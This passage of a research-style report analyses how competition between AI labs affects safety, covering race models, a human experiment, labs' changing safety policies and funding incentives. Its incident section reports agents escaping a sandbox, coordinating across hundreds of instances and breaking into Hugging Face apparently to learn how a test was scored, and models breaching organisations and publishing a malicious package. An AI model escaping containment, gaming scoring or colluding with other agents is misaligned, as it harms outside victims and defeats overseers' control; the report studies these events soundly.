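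These numbers refer to cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When that probability is 75%, a racing lab delays another month only if the delay cuts the probability by at least about 2 percentage points.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force or both. The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Three labs | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
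|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan finds that removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. For example, a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger reacts more strongly to any reward for speed.

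When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the share of the gap explained by the contest falls to 69% if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average over both orders is 44%, compared with 65% in the 75% case.

Gan's percentages are based on assumptions, not measurements of the AI industry. Gan assumed that racing labs would use half of their computing for research, calculated how much of this the other forces could explain, and set the strength of the contest to account for the rest. The 75% probability comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to explain the assumed speed without any contest. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so its labs earn nothing from the computing they use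 to serve customers.

The direction of the effects is more informative than their size. If labs race, the probability of catastrophe falls to 53% with two labs and rises to 81% with four or five. Halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates lowers the probability to 49%. The result on the number of labs agrees with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, even though each of Gan's labs brings its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed total.

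The labs in Gan's model also undo part of any improvement in safety. If a rule makes every lab raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing from customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% with the same safety effort and a common rule on capability research. Requiring more safety work is therefore much less effective if each lab can still choose its speed.

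When one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe still falls to 57%, but this reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments, because in their model a credible promise to slow down makes competitors slow down too. Gan finds that rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. With three labs, this happens if the prize for leading is worth less than three times what each lab would keep without it.

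According to Gan, open publication would remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring all of them closer to danger. The labs would then slow to the common pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish, so openness would achieve less.

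### A race between paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with human players. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company racing against another participant. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

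If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end also won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split this prize. However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

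These rules rewarded a little risk even in the most dangerous group. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe once against such an opponent would win the whole prize but face a 10% chance of losing it, earning 99 units on average.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
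|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was almost no difference. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but they found no significant evidence of this.

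The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than each of the others. These differences were small to moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation, and barely significant (p = 0.049). But the experimenters added this group later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant.

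The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last choice. In the simpler of the main analyses, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 2.4. This fits the idea that risk-taking spreads from one competitor to another. It also means that players tended to be careful when their opponent had been, as the firms are when pacing holds in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

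The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is much weaker than the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper suggests. They looked for this effect only after their predictions had failed. They found that when both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

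Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The data are consistent with fear of falling behind causing unsafe choices in some situations, but they don't show that it does so in general.

The experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the formal models, a lab's risk-taking can harm the other labs too. This gives each lab another reason to rush, because it bears only part of the harm, but also another reason to cooperate.

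A company could take more or less risk than a volunteer playing for £2 in a nine-round game. It has far more to lose, along with lawyers, a board and a lasting reputation, but it also has investors and staff who want it to win. Participants saw their opponent's last move after every round, whereas a lab may learn about a rival's shortcut months later or never. The tendency to copy a competitor seems the most likely result to apply to companies, since it doesn't depend on the size of the prize, but an experiment with executives or records of real decisions would be much better evidence.

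### What would make care the better choice?

The outcome of the two-lab example depends on its numbers. The table changes one feature at a time and shows the point beyond which each lab does better by being careful, whatever the other lab does.

| Change to the example | When care becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| Each lab that rushes adds more to the probability of disaster | It adds more than 35.6 percentage points, instead of 10 |
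| A lab pays a fee for rushing | The fee is more than 20.5 |
| The winner gives the loser part of the prize | The loser gets more than 40.2% |
| Customers prefer reliable products, so rushing against a careful rival wins less often | The rushing lab wins less than 55.9% of the time, instead of 80% |

Liability increases what a disaster costs the lab. In the example, the lab would have to expect damages of more than 205. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to make it pay. So liability is better suited to limited accidents than to catastrophes, unless the law also requires insurance or a deposit in advance.

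A fee avoids this problem because the lab pays before anything goes wrong. Economists call a charge that matches the harm to others a Pigouvian fee. Rushing adds 10 percentage points to the probability of disaster, so if a disaster would cost everyone else 1,000, the fee would be 100. That is nearly five times what it takes to deter rushing. The regulator would need a fair estimate of the added risk and some way to tell that a lab was rushing.

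*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) combines such a fee with a reason to join voluntarily. A broker arranges for labs to share computing power and data, and charges them enough to cover the extra risk from the resulting faster progress. Labs that cheat lose access to later deals. The proposal works only if sharing is worth much more to the labs than the fee, making such deals directly would be expensive, and the broker starts before progress becomes too rapid.

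Sharing the prize reduces the reward for coming first, but the effect depends on who receives the share. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. If half of the prize in the example went to the public, every payoff would halve and both labs would still rush. The promise would help if the labs also feared a loss beyond the prize, because a loss of 102.5, rather than 205, would then be enough to make them careful. It would also help if a lab's leaders valued the public benefit of a rival's victory, which corresponds to lower enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.

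Customers who pay for reliability could reduce the pressure to take risks, even without any agreement between labs. A bank that wants predictable software, for example, may prefer the lab that tests for longer. But customers can judge the reliability only of the products they use. A lab could earn their trust with a dependable product and still take risks with an unreleased model, or take risks that no customer would notice until it was too late.

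Toby Ord doubts that labs would end up with very little safety. In the unpublished article *AI races*, he argues that they would all have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research. In the two-lab example, a coin toss would be worth 47.5 to each lab, 10 more than racing, if the winner then worked carefully and alone with a 5% probability of disaster. But the loser of the toss would expect nothing by staying out and 68 by coming back and rushing, so the labs would need some way to hold it to the deal.

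## Has competition weakened the labs' safety practice?

In most models of an AI race, labs take fewer precautions when the contest is close. Real labs have clearly weakened some of their safety promises because of competition. Outsiders can't easily tell whether competition has also weakened the labs' safety practice, since they rarely see the decisions and a lab may drop a safeguard because it didn't work.

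A strong case needs evidence that a lab reduced a safeguard because of its rivals, and not simply because of something it had learned. One way to check is to ask whether a lab with no rivals would have made the same change. The case is partial if the reduction is clear but the reason isn't, and weak if even the reduction is doubtful.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains that commitment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions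 for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Security against theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
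| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would have to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher | The threshold is higher (two years of past AI progress in one), and making such a case is a recommendation for the industry |
| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

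The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, but now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

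Anthropic's two promises to delay both concern models that could greatly accelerate AI research. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Neither applies if Anthropic has a close rival and can't tell whether that rival is safe, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic could still choose to delay. If it goes ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, its board and the trust that elects most of its directors must approve the risk report.

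Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives more reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

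*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) puts less weight on competition. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, describes it as mainly a repair of design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally understood that the old policy would then require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

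Anthropic staff assessed risk knowing that declaring a threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He had also found that staff worked hard towards ambitious goals they could reach, such as blocking attempts to get past the models' refusals, but felt little urgency about the distant security goals.

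Some of these lessons would apply even to a lab without rivals. Biological tests would be just as ambiguous, and state hackers would be just as hard to stop. But that lab could wait until it had better tests or better security. Most of the reasons not to wait depend on other developers continuing. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

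There is strong evidence that competition weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause, but the pledge was about future actions, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to see the change more positively because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. Still, the old pledge made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

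Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the revision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

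OpenAI presented this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and attached conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than the headline clause suggests, but the check on overall risk could be easy to pass. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk. If every lab reasoned this way, requirements across the industry could drift towards those of the least careful developer.

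The clause lists competition as a possible reason for lowering safeguards but doesn't itself lower any, so it is weak evidence of a reduction. OpenAI made a clearer reduction in the same update. It removed persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, from the risks the framework tracks and left it to usage policies and monitoring. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this change. The change is only partial evidence that competition weakened safety practice, because it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was responding to rivals.

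### Disputes over whether labs followed their own rules

A lab can also keep a written rule but interpret it leniently. Gallagher describes three disputes in a piece for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

| Lab | The lab's rule | What it did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" rating for cyber capability triggers safeguards against misaligned behaviour | In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex with that rating and acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods |
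| Google | A material increase in performance triggers new safety evaluations | In February 2026, it released an update to Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and pointed to evaluations of the older model | The update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google had also done additional evaluations |
| xAI | A model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test can't be released | One week after publishing this rule in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply |

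The xAI case is the clearest breach, because the model exceeded a numerical limit. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts autonomously, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

The OpenAI dispute is about how to interpret its cyber rule. OpenAI said the rule depended on long-range autonomy, which it had no reliable way to measure. Two outside critics, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 revision, had already pointed out that cyber capability was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A narrow reading of the cyber rule therefore mattered more than it might seem.

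Google's case concerns disclosure more than testing. One week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the public used a frontier model for a week before Google published an account of its risks, though Google may have tested it privately.

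These cases are at best partial evidence that competition weakened safety practice, because nothing in them shows that the labs acted in response to a rival. Any company that judges its own compliance has a reason to be lenient when a product is ready to sell. Competition makes a delay more expensive, but a lab without rivals would also lose revenue by waiting.

Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary policy, where it could change them more freely. OpenAI also has a separate document for Californian and European requirements. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

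### Testing time and disclosure

The best-known evidence on testing time is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut test periods from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model, in 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. If they were right, the cuts are strong evidence that safety practice weakened.

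Better methods could explain part of the change. OpenAI's policy revision of the same month relied partly on "scalable evaluations", tests that staff can repeat often with little extra work. Software can run thousands of questions overnight, but it can't replace a tester who spends weeks looking for a capability that nobody thought to ask about. The labs don't routinely publish how long each test period lasted, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the trend continued.

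In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. A lab without rivals might well have made the same choice, so the change is weak evidence that competition harmed testing.

Fast development can undermine safety tests even if no one shortens them. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial of whether the models would help people do dangerous work. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A lab can therefore know less about its newest model than it did about an older one, even if it spends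 more on testing.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025. According to Gallagher, the report found that the policies' effectiveness was uncertain and that outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed them.

### What insiders and experts report

Several lab leaders and employees say that competition affects safety decisions. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, Axios reported. Karnofsky's account is more useful because it describes a mechanism, pressure on the staff who decide whether a model is dangerous. It also supports his argument for the policy he wrote, so it isn't entirely disinterested.

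A resignation is evidence of weaker safety practice only if the person leaving can describe a safeguard that the lab weakened. Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton both left Anthropic in 2026, Coxon in September. Coxon's departure shows that at least one researcher took the danger seriously enough to leave, but he objected to the race to self-improving AI as a whole. He could be right about that even if Anthropic had never dropped a safety test.

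In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much wider group of 272 international experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds in late 2025.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It averaged 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score.

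The experts also estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by late 2030. Assuming that companies and governments continued their existing practices, their average estimate was 16.6% for competitive dynamics (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic measures against the risks, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%, while their estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%. The experts therefore expected these measures to reduce the danger from competition by roughly 40% or more.

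As Saeri and colleagues emphasise, these figures are averages of people's beliefs. The two examples of catastrophe are also far from equivalent, since a wave of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. And the experts were predicting harm, not reporting whether labs had reduced their safeguards. Their answers are good evidence that concern about competition extends well beyond a few former employees, but they can't show that any particular lab weakened its safety practice.

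### Where safety practice has improved

Competition can also reward responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

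thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. He also objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. In his view, even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed.

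The spread of safety policies offers some support for Amodei. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done so. Policies are less valuable than safeguards, but some safeguards followed. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's policy led it to build stronger defences against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons than it would otherwise have had. Building them took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Some other companies have added similar filters for biological weapons.

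Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company also met one of its new public goals almost three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters on 6 October 2026. The system was meant to match or exceed what hundreds of outside participants found when Anthropic offered rewards for such weaknesses. Anthropic set the goal and also judged whether it had been met.

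Outside testing and reporting have grown too. Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and the company must now explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

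Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks in November 2026 and moved technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Earlier that year, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier lab would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. The delay is a modest counterexample if six weeks counts as significant and a safety policy was the reason.

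The evidence that customers reward safety is weaker. Amodei says customers sometimes have the same effect as recruits, and Anthropic's app became more popular after its dispute with the Defense Department. But those consumers were responding to a public stand on weapons and surveillance. Business customers can't reward precautions they never see, such as how a lab contains its unreleased models.

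Labs made these improvements while their rivals were close behind, so competition doesn't always weaken safety practice. But OpenAI introduced many of its changes only after a serious accident.

### Haste or ordinary error in the 2026 incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

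On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Neither company had deliberately removed a safeguard. Competition could still be partly to blame if it discouraged them from adding protections.

OpenAI later tested this indirectly by replaying the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring in place. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system checks a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, uses other models to review that model's reasoning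 and actions, and alerts people when it finds a problem.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%. At that rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips could do about 17% less training and testing if it monitored everything. A lab in a close race has an obvious reason to put off monitoring until something goes wrong.

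The replay probably makes prevention look easier than it was. OpenAI built the new system knowing what the agents had done, and an alert helps only if someone responds in time. The technical lesson OpenAI draws is that it shouldn't have relied on sandboxing alone. A lab without rivals could have made the same mistake, because nobody had much experience containing hundreds of capable agents working together.

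Another incident in September supports the explanation that ordinary error was to blame. By then, OpenAI had strengthened its controls and knew that another escape would be embarrassing. A model in training still reached the live internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This time, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

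The mistakes look like ordinary errors, while the lack of monitoring in July looks more like underinvestment. Competition could plausibly explain that, but the link is an inference, so this is a partial case. Similar failures at two rival labs could reflect the same pressure or the same lack of experience. OpenAI's internal records could help settle the question if they show whether anyone proposed such monitoring before July and, if so, why the company didn't build it.

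## How does the pressure influence which safety work gets funded?

Competitive pressure makes it easier to fund safety work that improves the product, fits a release schedule or produces a score that managers can track, and harder to fund slow research on unlikely but severe failures. OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its own agents within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, once a hypothetical failure had caused real damage. Outsiders can't measure this bias directly because they can't see the labs' safety budgets.

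### Who pays for safety research

No reliable public figure exists for any frontier lab's spending on safety research, or for the world's total in 2026. The labs probably spend the most. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. If 5% of that had gone to safety, the share in Gan's illustrative model, the company would have spent about $450 million on it in six months. Anthropic's operating loss for the same period was $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. Doubling the safety spending without cutting anything else would have increased that loss by about 65%.

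Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and also designs Claude's persona, the character customers talk to. An accountant could classify that team as safety or product development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* counted about 60 research teams at Anthropic working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. That count doesn't show the teams' size or cost, and it includes economic research, which is different from research on controlling AI.

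OpenAI has been just as unspecific. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had shifted resources towards safety. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (written arguments that a training run is safe enough to start) have real costs. He called those costs worthwhile but gave no total.

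Outside funders publish more, and the table lists some of the larger announcements. The announcements cover different periods, so adding them up wouldn't give an annual total.

| Funder and year announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | £100 million | Starting the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |
| ARIA, a UK government research agency, 2024 | £59 million | AI with mathematical guarantees of safety |
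| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Technical safety research |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, 2025 | £15 million | Alignment research |
| Frontier Model Forum and donors, 2023 | More than $10 million | Independent safety research |
| OpenAI, 2023 | $10 million | Research on aligning superhuman AI |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the field's best-known philanthropic funder. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

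Much larger sums could come from Anthropic's shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company issued 846,840,960 shares to a subsidiary with a public benefit purpose. At the closing price on 30 November 2026, they were worth about $90 billion. The seven founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their own shares eventually. But a public benefit can be almost anything, so this money can't be assumed to fund safety work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes another $200 million that Anthropic has committed to studying AI's effects on economies and society with governments, but this isn't technical safety research.

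A foundation that holds shares in an AI lab also has a conflict of interest. It has less to give if the lab's value falls, so it would lose money by funding research that leads governments to slow the lab down. It might fund that research anyway, and it could avoid the conflict by selling the shares first.

### Why some safety work is easier to fund

Suppose a lab has to choose between two safety projects that cost $200 million each. The first makes the model's answers more reliable and raises revenue by 1%. For a lab with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that is worth about $680 million a year before costs. The second lowers the annual probability of a disaster by one in 10,000. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, the second project is worth $1 billion a year to the world. But the owners of a lab worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the project is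 worth only $100 million a year to them. If they counted only one year of benefits, they would turn it down, even though it is worth five times its cost to the world.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate one way investors could help. Anthropic's shares opened at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Owners with that much to lose would roughly break even on the second project in a year. A high share price therefore gives shareholders a stronger reason to prevent disasters, if they believe in the danger. Convincing them is harder, because nobody can measure a change of one in 10,000 in the probability of something that has never happened, while the manager of the first project can show a graph of revenue.

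Deadlines also favor safety work that can be scheduled. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system to find weaknesses in its weapons filters. It had "moderate confidence" of success because its staff already had a technical path in mind, and they could check the result against what outsiders had found. A proposal to find out whether a much more capable model would hide its aims has no such path and no obvious finishing date. Karnofsky had seen a similar lack of urgency about Anthropic's distant security goals.

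Corporate law allows companies to fund unprofitable projects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. But the law sets no minimum for safety, so the people who run the company still decide how much safety work to fund.

### From human feedback to research on slowing down

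The kinds of safety work differ in how much a lab gets back from them, and how soon.

| Work | What the lab gains | When results appear |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | A more helpful product | Days to months |
| Misuse filters | Fewer scandals and permission to release stronger models | Weeks to months |
| Evaluations | Evidence for its release decision | Before each release, if they are quick |
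| Interpretability | Better monitoring and debugging, if it works | Often years |
| Theoretical alignment | Possibly a safer way to build later systems | Unknown |
| Research on slowing down | Protection from rivals, if they slow down too | Depends on governments and rivals |

Training from human feedback is the clearest case of safety work that sells. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. If two answers have scores a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

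P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards high-scoring answers. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A lab would pay for this gain even if it had no interest in safety. But the method teaches a model to please the people who rate it, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

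Misuse filters are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. They use computing power and sometimes annoy legitimate customers, so they bring in less money than human feedback does. A lab still has good commercial reasons to build them, since a terrorist attack carried out with its model's help could ruin the lab. Quick evaluations fit the release schedule, but longer ones can finish after the model being tested is obsolete.

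Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, used to look like pure science. OpenAI now uses some of that work in its daily operations to monitor its models' internal activity for suspicious patterns. A funder who had demanded a practical use at the start would probably have cut the research.

Theoretical alignment is the study, often mathematical, of how to build systems that stay safe however capable they become. Most of it may never produce anything a lab can use, which is partly why ARIA's programme matters. Research on slowing AI development includes ways for one country to check that another has limited its training. As the race models predict, a lab might benefit from a slowdown that bound everyone, but by funding this research it would also pay for tools that governments could use to restrict its business. The employees who signed *Pacing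 the Frontier* asked the US government to support such research.

### When competition produces too much safety research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the economics of accidents to explain why competition can lead companies to do too much safety research or too little. Trout recommends more insurance and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products, but the company didn't fund Trout's research.

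Competition gives companies more reason to prevent accidents that hurt their customers than accidents that hurt other people. If customers can see that a product is unsafe, they will pay less for it or leave. When rival products are close substitutes, a small improvement in safety can win many customers, and companies may spend more on safety than it is worth to society. This incentive is much weaker when customers can't see the danger or the victims aren't customers.

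Another problem is that rivals can copy safety research without paying for it, which economists call a spillover. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how the incentives could work for a project that costs 10.

| Project | Gain to the lab that pays | Gain to everyone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible safety feature that takes customers from rivals | 15 | 6 | The lab funds it, though it is worth less than it costs |
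| A technique that four labs can copy | 4 | 16 | No lab funds it alone |
| Protection against a disaster that mostly hurts outsiders | 5 | 50 | The lab doesn't fund it |

Splitting a market among more companies can further weaken each company's incentive to develop safety techniques. A technique costs about the same to invent whether it protects a million customers or ten million, so a company with fewer customers gets less from it. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites one study that found that concentrated industries spent more on pollution control, and later work that contradicts it.

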